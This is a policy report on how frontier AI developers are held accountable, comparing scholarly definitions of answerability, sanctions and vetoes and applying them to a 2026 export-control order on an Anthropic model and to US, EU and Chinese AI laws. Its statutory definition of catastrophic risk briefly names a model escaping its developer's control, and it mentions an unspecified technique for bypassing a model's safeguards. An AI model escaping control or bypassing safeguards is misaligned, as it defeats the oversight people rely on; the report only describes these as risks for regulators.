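# Answerability, sanctions and veto power in the oversight of frontier AI

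## What accountability means and who oversees frontier AI

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Some of the harms these models might contribute to, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, could kill so many people that a fine or an apology afterwards would mean little. Legislators, regulators and the public therefore want some control over what these companies do, which they usually call "accountability". Scholars of public administration have argued for decades about what the word covers. Their vocabulary helps separate three powers that an overseer may hold over a company: to demand an explanation, to penalize the company afterwards, and to block an action beforehand.

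### Actor and forum

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor (a person or organisation) has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum (a person or body, such as a regulator, court, legislature or professional association). The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

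Accountability usually has three stages. In the explanation stage, the actor tells the forum what it did, how it did it and what resulted, and after a failure it must also give reasons. In the debate and judgement stage, the forum can challenge the information as inadequate or the conduct as illegitimate, and can then approve or condemn the conduct. In the third stage, the actor may face consequences, which range from fines and criminal penalties to a minister's resignation or a career ended by bad publicity. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly because a forum can also reward, and partly because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish.

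The body that hears the explanation can be different from the one that acts on it. For example, an audit office can expose waste without having the power to order anyone to stop it. Parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency. For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, but they don't have to occur. Other scholars consider explanation and debate sufficient.

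A company that posts a document on its website has been transparent, but on Bovens's definition it has not yet given an account to anyone, because no particular body is required to read the document or able to question the company about it.

Bovens wrote about public bodies, mainly those of the European Union, so applying his definition to private companies takes some care. Voters delegate power to legislators, who delegate it to ministers, and those who delegate power can ask how it was used. No one delegated power to OpenAI in this way. But the definition doesn't require delegation, since a court can call an official to account without having appointed him. Without delegation, a forum's claim on an AI developer has to rest on a law, a contract or the fact that other people bear the risk.

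People also use "accountable" as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) calls this accountability as a virtue, a readiness to behave openly, fairly and responsively. The standard shifts with the role, the period and the politics of whoever applies it. This makes the virtue hard to measure, and it also lets people invoke the word freely. Bovens cites a survey by the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, who found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, though most of those bills hardly mentioned it again.

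This report treats accountability as a mechanism, a relation between an actor and a forum, and examines what the forum can do, however well or badly the actor behaves. An AI developer that voluntarily publishes long reports and invites outside testers shows some accountability as a virtue, but it can stop doing so next year. The mechanism still applies to a developer with little of that virtue, such as one that answers a subpoena late and grudgingly. The mechanism does rely on the idea of accountability as a virtue in one respect, because a forum needs a standard of good conduct to judge an actor, and such standards are still new for frontier AI.

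### A model release as an example

Answerability is the duty to inform a forum about one's conduct and to justify it. Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Monday. On the Thursday before, a state official writes to ask why the company believes the model will not help an amateur culture a dangerous virus, and the law obliges the company to reply. If the official has no power beyond requiring an answer, the company can release the model on Monday even if the official finds the reply weak.

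Suppose that someone later uses the model to do serious damage, and a court fines the company for having misdescribed its safeguards. The fine is a sanction, a penalty that someone imposes after the fact. Sanctions can also be informal, as when customers, staff or investors leave. A sanction comes too late to prevent the damage that triggered it, so it can protect people only if the company expects it beforehand. Bovens describes this effect when he writes that many actors anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust their policies in advance.

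A veto is the power to block an action before anyone takes it, usually by withholding a required approval. If the company needs a regulator's signature to release the model and the regulator does not sign, the company may not release it on Monday.

With a stop order, an official can halt something already under way. If she learns that a released model's safeguards have failed, she can order the company to switch it off. This works only while the company controls whether the model runs. Once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

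The veto fits a little awkwardly into Bovens's scheme. He lists it among the consequences an actor may face, yet he describes accountability as retrospective and separates it from control, which includes orders and incentives that apply without the actor having to explain anything. Whether a veto counts as accountability probably depends on what comes before it. In Bovens's example, a parliament may require ministers to justify their position on the eve of a European council meeting, and may force them to change it if the justification is unconvincing. A veto of that kind is the last stage of an accounting, whereas a flat prohibition with no hearing is only control. For catastrophic risk, it also helps to distinguish vetoes from sanctions, because only a veto can be used before the harm occurs.

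On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get US permission before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to them (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, 2026). Formally, this was a licensing rule that gave the government a veto over future access. But Fable 5 was already on the market, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*, 2026). The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, so in practice the rule worked as a stop order.

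Much of the explanation came after the government ordered access suspended. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. Talks with officials followed, and Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filter, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, though it is an interested party. In the same statement, it supported letting government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, but objected that the directive had not come through one.

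Ghaffary and Eastland report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company would at first offer its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved, because the government had asked it to. The request was not legally a veto, but it may have felt like one, coming two weeks after the Fable order.

### Frontier developers, catastrophic risks and safety documents

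California law defines several of the terms that recur in this field. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

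A catastrophic risk, in the same Act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to have done one of three kinds of thing:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
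- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. It excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents, however large the total.

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits such risks across all its models. It typically sets capability thresholds, describes the tests for them and lists the safeguards that apply once a model crosses one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. For the model due out on Monday, the developer might argue that the model cannot guide an amateur through culturing a virus, or that if it can, its filters stop nearly every attempt.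 Each claim would rest on named tests, and a critic could challenge any step in the argument. A company could follow its framework fully and still have no argument that this model is safe enough to release.

### Filed documents and approved ones

A safety document's usefulness to an overseer depends more on whether the developer must wait for it to be reviewed than on its length. Under California's filing system, a large developer must write a framework, publish it, comply with it and review it every year. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments, before or at the same time as the release. The developer can therefore lawfully release a model before any official has read the report.

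The state also does not specify what a good framework contains. Staff of the California Assembly, analysing an earlier version of the bill, wrote that it set no particular standards for the plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The Act as passed still lets each developer define its own thresholds. The developer decides how much to promise in its framework, but the state can enforce those promises. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about it, violates the Act and can face civil penalties.

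Under an approval system, the regulator has to find the document good enough before the action can start, just as a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine. The document itself could be identical to one submitted under a filing system. The two systems differ most clearly when the overseer does nothing because it is short of staff or does not understand what it has received. The release then goes ahead under filing but not under approval.

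No US law in force requires approval of this kind for frontier models in general, but drafts exist. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a bill under which laboratories would need a license from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department could set and change the threshold for what counts as advanced. A draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would instead put the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or of more than $1 billion in damage. The model would stay available until the judge agreed.

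### The overseers

Bovens sorts accountability forums into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. Frontier developers in the United States now face most of these types, but the forums' powers differ greatly.

The binding rules come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Federal safeguards are largely voluntary, and a set of congressional proposals has yet to become law (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026). Congress can still act as an accountability forum without passing a law. After the Democrats won both houses in November 2026, incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A committee with subpoena power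 can make executives explain themselves under oath, but it could not keep a model off the market without a law and someone to enforce it.

Administrative bodies do the routine monitoring. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents within 15 days of their discovery, along with periodic summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. It may pass the incident reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. As with the audit offices Bovens describes, one body receives the information and another may act on it. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, but testing a model does not in itself give an agency the power to block its release. Courts become involved when someone brings a case.

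There is almost no professional accountability in frontier AI. A disciplinary tribunal can bar a doctor from practising, but no comparable body exists for the people who train frontier models. Journalists, customers, employees and investors can do a company serious damage, but it mostly has no duty to explain itself to them beyond what contracts and securities law require.

In late 2026, many people question a developer, fewer can penalize it, and very few can block a release. The Commerce Department did use export controls to stop Fable 5, but Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about whether those controls can be used for that purpose.

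Whether this is a bad arrangement depends on how well each power protects against catastrophe. Bovens gives three reasons for wanting accountability in government: it lets citizens control officeholders, restrains the abuse of power, and helps organisations learn from their errors. The third reason is weaker for catastrophic risk, because the first serious error may be the catastrophe. To help prevent one, an explanation has to change what the developer does or alert someone who can change it, and a penalty has to deter the developer in advance. A veto has to block the right models, even though the official who holds it may know less about them than the company does.

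The other question is whether explanation without consequences counts as accountability. This matters in practice because much of what US law now requires of frontier developers is explanation. If a developer can publish a poor account of its risks without consequences, a legislature that believes it has made the company accountable may only have made it produce more documentation.

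## Whether explanation without consequences counts as accountability

Scholars who disagree about whether explanation is enough for accountability mostly start from the same two parts, answerability and enforcement. Andreas Schedler uses these terms in *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?*, a Spanish reworking of his 1999 English essay, where enforcement means that someone can punish officials who have violated their duties. Goetz and Jenkins (2004) adopt both parts in their encyclopedia entry *Accountability* and describe enforcement as punishing poor or criminal performance. The dispute is over what to call a case that has answerability without enforcement.

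### Accountability with a part missing

Schedler gives strong reasons for wanting punishment. In Nigeria's Second Republic (1979–83), a code of conduct required officials to declare their assets regularly. A special bureau was supposed to check the declarations, but it never had the staff or money to investigate properly. The legislature never passed the law needed to set up the tribunal that would have punished offenders. Bribery, embezzlement and vote-buying ran out of control, and public disillusionment helped bring on the military coup of 1983. Since both the checking and the punishment failed, it is hard to tell how much the lack of penalties mattered by itself.

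Schedler is dismissive of Mexican human rights commissions that investigate abuses but can only issue nonbinding recommendations. He calls this "accountability light". If a police officer murders an unarmed prisoner and goes free, Schedler doesn't think a newspaper report on the crime, or an ombudsman's recommendation to arrest the officer, is enough.

Later in the same essay, though, Schedler accepts a broader range of cases. A full example of accountability has information, justification and punishment, but he counts a case as accountability of some kind even if it lacks one or two of them. Central bankers who accept the idea of accountability take it to mean explaining their decisions in public after making them in private, without facing a penalty. The truth commissions in Chile and South Africa exposed past crimes and had little power beyond that. At the other extreme, the Indonesian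 students who demanded President Suharto's resignation in 1998 had no interest in hearing his reasons. Schedler says explicitly that such cases are narrow but not necessarily deficient.

The best way to reconcile these two positions is probably to consider how serious the conduct was. Schedler holds that a penalty should be proportionate to the offence, and he doubts that truth commissions are a good example of accountability without punishment because the crimes were so grave. A central banker who raises interest rates has made a judgement within his powers, so there may be nothing to punish, whereas the police officer has committed a crime.

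An AI developer that explains why it chose one test for dangerous biological knowledge over another looks like the banker, while one that conceals a failed test looks more like the officer. A developer that openly releases a model with a small chance of contributing to mass death is harder to place. California's Act lets each developer set its own thresholds, so a regulator there has no agreed standard under which such a release would be misconduct.

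Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, wants "accountability" defined more strictly. He counted well over 100 subtypes and usages in the literature, and worries that studies using different meanings will produce results that nobody can compare. He holds that a concept has a fixed set of defining features, so a case that lacks one of them belongs to a different concept. He recommends grouping such cases with accountability under a broader category, "methods of limiting power", so that researchers can compare accountability with public shame and economic pressure without giving all three the same name.

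Lindberg rejects versions of accountability that have no sanctions. He argues that without any sanction, decision-makers hold themselves to account only as much as they like.

Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, quotes a similarly demanding definition that the political scientist Richard Mulgan published in 2000. Mulgan requires that a person or body give the account to someone external. One side must seek answers and rectification while the other responds and accepts sanctions, and those who call for the account must assert a right of superior authority. Ackerman thinks the last requirement goes too far, because one legislator can hold another to the party platform, and having the power to punish someone does not make the punisher a superior.

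This affects how to describe a developer's business partners. Suppose a large customer demands to see a company's safety tests and threatens to cancel its contract if the answers are poor. The customer can impose a heavy cost, but it lacks a court's authority over the company. This is commercial pressure under Mulgan's definition, but it could be accountability under Ackerman's if his definition, which he wrote for public officials, is extended to companies.

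Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, separates transparency from accountability and divides accountability into a "soft" form, in which an institution has to answer for its conduct, and a "hard" form, in which it can also face sanctions. He mainly challenges the assumption that transparency generates accountability, pointing out that publicity works through shame and the shameless may not mind exposure. He therefore asks which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions. Fox (2023), in *Rethinking 'What Counts' as Accountability*, still finds the idea of accountability "malleable, ambiguous — and contested", which makes it hard to know which strategies strengthen it.

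### What the penalty is for

Lindberg's most useful point for disclosure laws is that accountability requires a right to punish an actor for failing to explain its decisions, but not for the decisions themselves. In his definition, an actor has some area of responsibility, and another body has the right to make the actor inform it and justify decisions in that area, and to punish a failure to do either. A right to punish the decisions as well gives that body more leverage, but the relationship is one of accountability without it. Lindberg describes the reasoning of another political theorist, Mark Philp, as very similar.

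His main example is an ombudsman, who can require an agency to hand over information and defend what it did. She typically can't punish the agency for the decision, but she can go to court if the agency refuses to explain it. Goetz and Jenkins, who want punishment for poor performance, would say this lacks enforcement.

Suppose, in the example of the Monday release, that the law lets the state official fine the company for ignoring her letter. The company replies honestly that its filters fail in one in twenty attempts and that it will release the model anyway. She can do nothing more. On Lindberg's definition, the company is still accountable to her because it could not have refused to answer without risking a fine. But that accountability covers only its explanation, and nobody has held it to account for the release.

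A legislature can therefore create accountability in Lindberg's sense without deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be. That is attractive when legislators know little about the technology, but it is also the main limitation of such a law, because a company can comply fully by being candid about a reckless plan.

The law also has to define what counts as a failure to explain. Silence is easy to identify, and an official with access to internal records can often prove a statement false, but it is harder to show that a vague answer is inadequate. Lindberg insists that accountability needs standards and some way of checking conduct against them, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the actor did what it should. If a statute requires a safety framework without saying what it must contain, a developer could publish four pages of generalities and the state would struggle to show a violation.

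Lindberg's example of a weak accountability relationship is a client who may ask a powerful patron what he does for his other clients but cannot verify the reply. An official who sees only a company's summary of its own tests is in much the same position.

California's Act partly goes beyond his minimum because it penalizes conduct as well as false explanations. Developers face penalties for breaking their frameworks, not just for making false statements about them, though they chose the standards in those frameworks themselves.

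Lindberg distinguishes power over an actor's explanation from power over its decision, but in one passage he says that the overseer may punish an actor who does not explain itself to the overseer's satisfaction. Read broadly, this would let an official who dislikes a release reject every reason the company offers and fine it each time, which would amount to power over the decision. A narrower rule that punishes only silence, omissions and falsehoods would preserve the distinction, but the official could not punish a company for a complete and truthful report that failed to convince her. A legislature that writes a disclosure law has to choose between these readings or leave the choice to the courts.

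### Explaining before the decision

Another dispute is whether accountability can come before an act at all. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a scholarly book, states the usual view that accountability "basically takes place ex post", though it accepts that a forum can monitor conduct as it happens and that policy-makers anticipate having to explain themselves. The intuition is that nobody can judge whether an actor has met its responsibilities until it has done something. In Lindberg's timeline, too, the actor acts, the overseer asks for reasons, the actor gives them or doesn't, and the overseer then decides whether to impose a sanction. If this is right, a regulator who refuses to let a company release a model is limiting the company's power by some means other than accountability.

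Ackerman argues that accountability can begin before a project is finished. While a highway is still being built, an overseer can ask how the planners developed the route or how the builders have organized the site. He cites two US statutes, the Administrative Procedure Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, as examples of accountability in advance. Before an agency can put a new regulation into effect, he writes, it has to disclose the content, justify it, and defend it in court if outside groups sue. Critics complain that this slows government down, but Ackerman replies that the delay does not stop this from being accountability.

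Waldrauch (1998), in *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability*, reports that the political scientist Philippe Schmitter argued at a 1997 conference in Vienna for recognizing "ex ante accountability", in which decision-makers answer for decisions they are about to make. Schedler's definition of accountability also covers both past and future actions.

A defender of the after-the-fact view can answer that a plan already exists when someone reviews it, so the review still looks backwards. Ackerman responds that every evaluation would then be after the fact, and the phrase would no longer distinguish anything. For AI models, the defender is partly right. By the time a regulator reviews a release, the company has trained the model, tested it and built the safeguards, and it can answer for all of this retrospectively. Only the release and what the company does afterwards are still in the future.

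A veto-holder can hold a company accountable if she hears its reasons before she decides. Schedler contrasts accountability with both the silent exercise of power and silent, one-sided control. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 was closer to silent control when it arrived, but the process became more like accountability once talks with the company began.

Schedler also argues that if one person completely controls another, it makes no sense for her to demand an explanation from him, and outsiders should question her instead. A regulator who approves or refuses a finished proposal leaves the company with many decisions to answer for, but one who dictates the design of each safeguard takes over some of those decisions and would have to answer for them herself if the safeguards failed.

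### Four arrangements under five definitions

It is easier to see where the definitions part ways by applying them to specific arrangements. Consider four ways in which a developer might come to produce a safety document:

- Under voluntary publication, the developer posts a safety framework because it wants to, and can take it down again.
- Under mandatory publication without penalty, a statute requires the framework, but nobody can punish a developer that publishes nothing.
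- Under mandatory publication with penalty, the state can fine the developer for a missing or false framework. It cannot fine it for releasing a risky model.
- Under prior approval, a regulator reads the developer's safety case, questions the company and then permits or refuses the release.

None of these scholars had AI developers in mind, so the entries in the table are inferences from their definitions. The last column uses Bovens's *Public Accountability* (2005), which lists the conditions for accountability more fully than his later definition.

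| Arrangement | Schedler | Fox | Mulgan | Lindberg | Bovens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | No, because nothing obliges the developer | Transparency only | No | No | Usually no |
| Mandatory publication without penalty | Yes, in a narrow form | Transparency, or soft accountability if the developer must answer questions | No | No | Yes, if a forum can question and judge the developer |
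| Mandatory publication with penalty | Yes, but the penalty covers only the document | Hard accountability, for the document | Yes, if an authority can also demand answers | Yes, if an overseer can also demand reasons | Yes, if a forum can question and judge the developer |
| Prior approval | Yes, for a future act | Soft, or hard if a refusal counts as a sanction | Yes | Yes, if a refusal counts as the sanction for a poor explanation | Yes |

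Voluntary publication fails almost every definition of accountability, mainly because the developer chooses how much to say. But Bovens allows an obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as long as the actor feels bound to explain itself to a particular forum and that forum can debate and judge the explanation. A developer that has publicly promised to answer questions from a named panel of outside scientists might qualify.

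The sharpest disagreement is over mandatory publication without penalty, and much of it comes from different ideas of what a sanction is. Bovens counts even the discomfort of giving an account in front of television cameras as a sanction, and Schedler describes public exposure as a soft form of punishment. If embarrassment is enough, almost every public explanation has consequences, and the question of whether explanation without consequences counts as accountability seldom arises. But as Fox points out, exposure may have little effect on the shameless. A developer with a reputation for caution may dread a critical headline that a less careful rival would ignore, so the same law could sanction one company and not the other.

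Adding a penalty brings most of the definitions closer to agreement, but it doesn't by itself create a forum. If the state can fine a developer for failing to post a framework but no official can ask a follow-up question, the developer has to publish but doesn't have to justify itself to anyone. Lindberg, Mulgan and Bovens would all consider this arrangement incomplete.

Prior approval meets each of these criteria for accountability if the regulator has to listen to the developer and a refusal counts as a consequence. Someone who thinks accountability only works after the fact would still call it a different check on power.

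### Disputes about words and disputes about effects

Some of these disagreements would disappear if the two sides listed the facts. Schedler and Lindberg can agree that a statute requires a report, that an office receives it and that nobody can punish a developer for ignoring the requirement. Schedler would call this narrow accountability and Lindberg would call it something else, but they could still expect the same behavior from the developer. The argument over whether a veto is accountability is also about the word, provided both sides agree on what the regulator must hear and what she can refuse.

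The best argument for Lindberg's strictness is that verbal disputes can still lead to bad inferences. He warns that findings about one type of accountability may not apply to another. Shareholders, for instance, can demand almost any information about a company and share an interest in its profits, whereas users of a public service have less power and more varied interests. If a study finds that accountability to shareholders improves a company's performance, a legislator should not cite it as evidence that a duty to publish safety frameworks will make AI models safer.

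Other disagreements are about what happens in practice. Lindberg's remark that decision-makers who face no sanctions explain only as much as they like is partly about what "accountability" means, but it is also a prediction that may sometimes be wrong. The Blavatnik School of Government summarizes work by Thomas Elston and Han Wong in which local governments changed their behaviour after learning of a serious service failure, even though no one penalized them. Whether AI companies would respond the same way is an empirical question, as is whether a fine for a false report would change a developer's decision to release a model.

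The definitions also differ over who should be able to demand an explanation, and neither better wording nor more data will settle this. Goetz and Jenkins describe accountability as a relationship between people with power and the people their actions affect. Lindberg says the people affected do not necessarily have the right to demand an account. An engineered pathogen could kill people in countries whose governments have no legal means of questioning the AI developer. On Lindberg's definition, the developer could be fully accountable to officials in California while owing people in those countries no explanation.

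## Powers granted by frontier AI laws and bills, 2024 to 2026

A legislature that wants to penalize AI developers has to decide which failures to penalize. Frontier AI laws and bills since 2024 have used four triggers:

- silence, when a developer does not publish a document, or report an incident, as the law requires;
- a false statement about a model's risks or safeguards;
- a broken plan, when a developer departs from its own safety framework;
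- unsafe conduct, when a developer releases or runs a model that is too dangerous, whatever it has published.

If a company plans to release a model on Monday and posts no report by then, that counts as silence. If it reports that its filters stop nearly every attempt to get help with a virus, but its own tests show otherwise, it has made a false statement. If it skips an outside test that its framework promised, it has broken its plan. But if it honestly reports that its filters are poor, and its framework never promised good ones, only a penalty for unsafe conduct can apply.

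Powers to block a model also differ. A true veto prevents release until someone approves it, whereas an order power allows release by default but lets an official intervene before or after launch.

The table below applies these distinctions to current laws. The last two rows cover American texts that a governor vetoed or had replaced.

| Law | Who explains what to whom | What triggers a penalty | Who can block or stop a model |
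|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers document their models, report serious incidents and answer requests from the European Commission | Silence, false statements, unsafe conduct, and broken commitments that the Commission has made binding | The Commission, by order |
| California SB 53 | Developers publish frameworks and model reports, and send incident reports and internal-use risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Silence, false statements, broken plans | Nobody under the Act |
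| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | As in California, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Silence, false statements, broken plans | Nobody under the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, but to the state emergency agency, with incident reports and a yearly outside audit also going to the attorney general | Silence (including a missing audit), false statements, broken plans | Nobody under the Act |
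| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers that choose to take part open their systems to independent assessors | None for a developer that stays out | Nobody |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers submit security assessments and filings to the internet regulator | Breaches of filing, content and data rules | The regulator, in practice before launch |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers publish safety protocols and report incidents to the attorney general | Any breach that caused harm or an imminent threat, including unsafe release | A court, if the attorney general sued |
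| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text (replaced) | Developers publish safety protocols and report incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division | Silence, false statements, unsafe conduct, failure to implement the protocol | A court, if the attorney general sued |

### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical laws. The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and a $500 million revenue line for large developers. New York's current text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day but doesn't require developers to have a framework or an audit until 2028.

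In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

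Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. But the main penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a start-up that lied about its model would break the law without facing those penalties. It might be liable under other laws, such as those against fraud.

All three laws also excuse a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a company would owe no penalty for reporting that its model lacks dangerous biological knowledge, even if its test missed some, as long as it had good reason to trust the test.

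These laws come closest to regulating the release itself by allowing penalties for developers that break their own frameworks. If a framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold without a particular safeguard, the developer can face a penalty for doing so anyway. But the developer can also rewrite the framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently weaken a commitment, release the model a few days later and explain the change weeks after the release. A careful reader might notice the change before the developer explains it, because the report that accompanies a new model has to summarize how the developer followed its framework.

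The states differ slightly in what they ask a framework to contain. All three list ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. California and Illinois ask how the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. If a company published only generalities, New York's attorney general would have a stronger case for noncompliance than enforcers in the other two states.

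### What state officials can ask for

None of the three laws clearly lets an official ask a developer follow-up questions and penalize a refusal to answer. New York and Illinois require each large developer to name a person to receive state inquiries, but don't explicitly require the company to reply. An attorney general who suspects a violation can probably use general investigative powers, which are useful in a lawsuit but fall short of the routine questioning that Bovens and Lindberg have in mind.

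New York could fix part of this without new legislation. Its regulator, which large developers fund in proportional shares, may adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. One possibility listed in the law is reporting on what happened after a critical incident.

State officials may learn about a dangerous model before its release from developers' reports on internal use. Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it, and large developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of that use, normally every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule on their own in California, but need the state's agreement in New York and Illinois. Quarterly summaries could easily miss a model that goes from internal testing to release in a few weeks.

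California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the laws do not give that authority any new power to switch the model off.

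Illinois also requires developers to commission a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. Under the bill's engrossed version, which predates final passage, a developer that fails to commission an audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

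The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, including whether the company followed its own framework. It doesn't cover whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. An auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework, though the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and might well criticize them.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law expressly allows officials to refuse one. New York's penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The attorney general might be able to seek more by treating the missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document.

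California's two newer laws concern outside assessment of AI, but neither requires a developer to have a model assessed before release. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A California State Senate press release describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, which would assess AI systems and models and would have to show expertise and sound methods. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. These laws could make outside assessments more trustworthy.

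### How California and New York dropped the ban on unsafe release

Legislators in both states originally passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

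Amendments further narrowed SB 53, the replacement that passed in 2025. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and made the internal-use risk assessments confidential. AGORA's copy of the Act provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. Under the Act, the state can penalize a developer for a misleading report but cannot ask a court to hold back the model.

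The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) said that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The attorney general could seek $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask for an injunction. A court might therefore have stopped a release even if the company had published everything honestly.

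An amendment later removed that ban. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill in December 2025 and negotiated the amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the entire article with a version of California's law. It also removed the injunction, the attorney general's right to see a nearly unredacted safety protocol on request, and a duty to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

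The amendment weakened some parts of the Act and strengthened others. The 2025 text punished only false statements that a developer made knowingly, while the current law can also penalize honest but unreasonable ones. The current law also covers risks from internal use more explicitly and has a dedicated regulator that can write rules. But a New York official who thinks a truthful, well-documented release is reckless can no longer use the Act against it.

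There is a reasonable case for not banning unsafe conduct itself. Under a ban on "unreasonable risk", a judge would have to decide how much risk is too much, when scientists do not agree on how to measure it and a developer may not know beforehand whether its conduct is legal. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But courts apply standards of reasonable care in many fields without a precise number, and a vague ban could at least reach the worst cases. Without such a ban, the law depends on companies to write good plans for themselves.

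### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, more power over developers than any of the American laws gives regulators. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate and secure these models, assess and mitigate their risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet these duties.

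The Commission can ask a developer for documents and information, and can evaluate a model through its API or source code. This makes it a full accountability forum. It can fine a developer for not answering, for giving false or incomplete answers, for refusing access, or for failing to mitigate systemic risk. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

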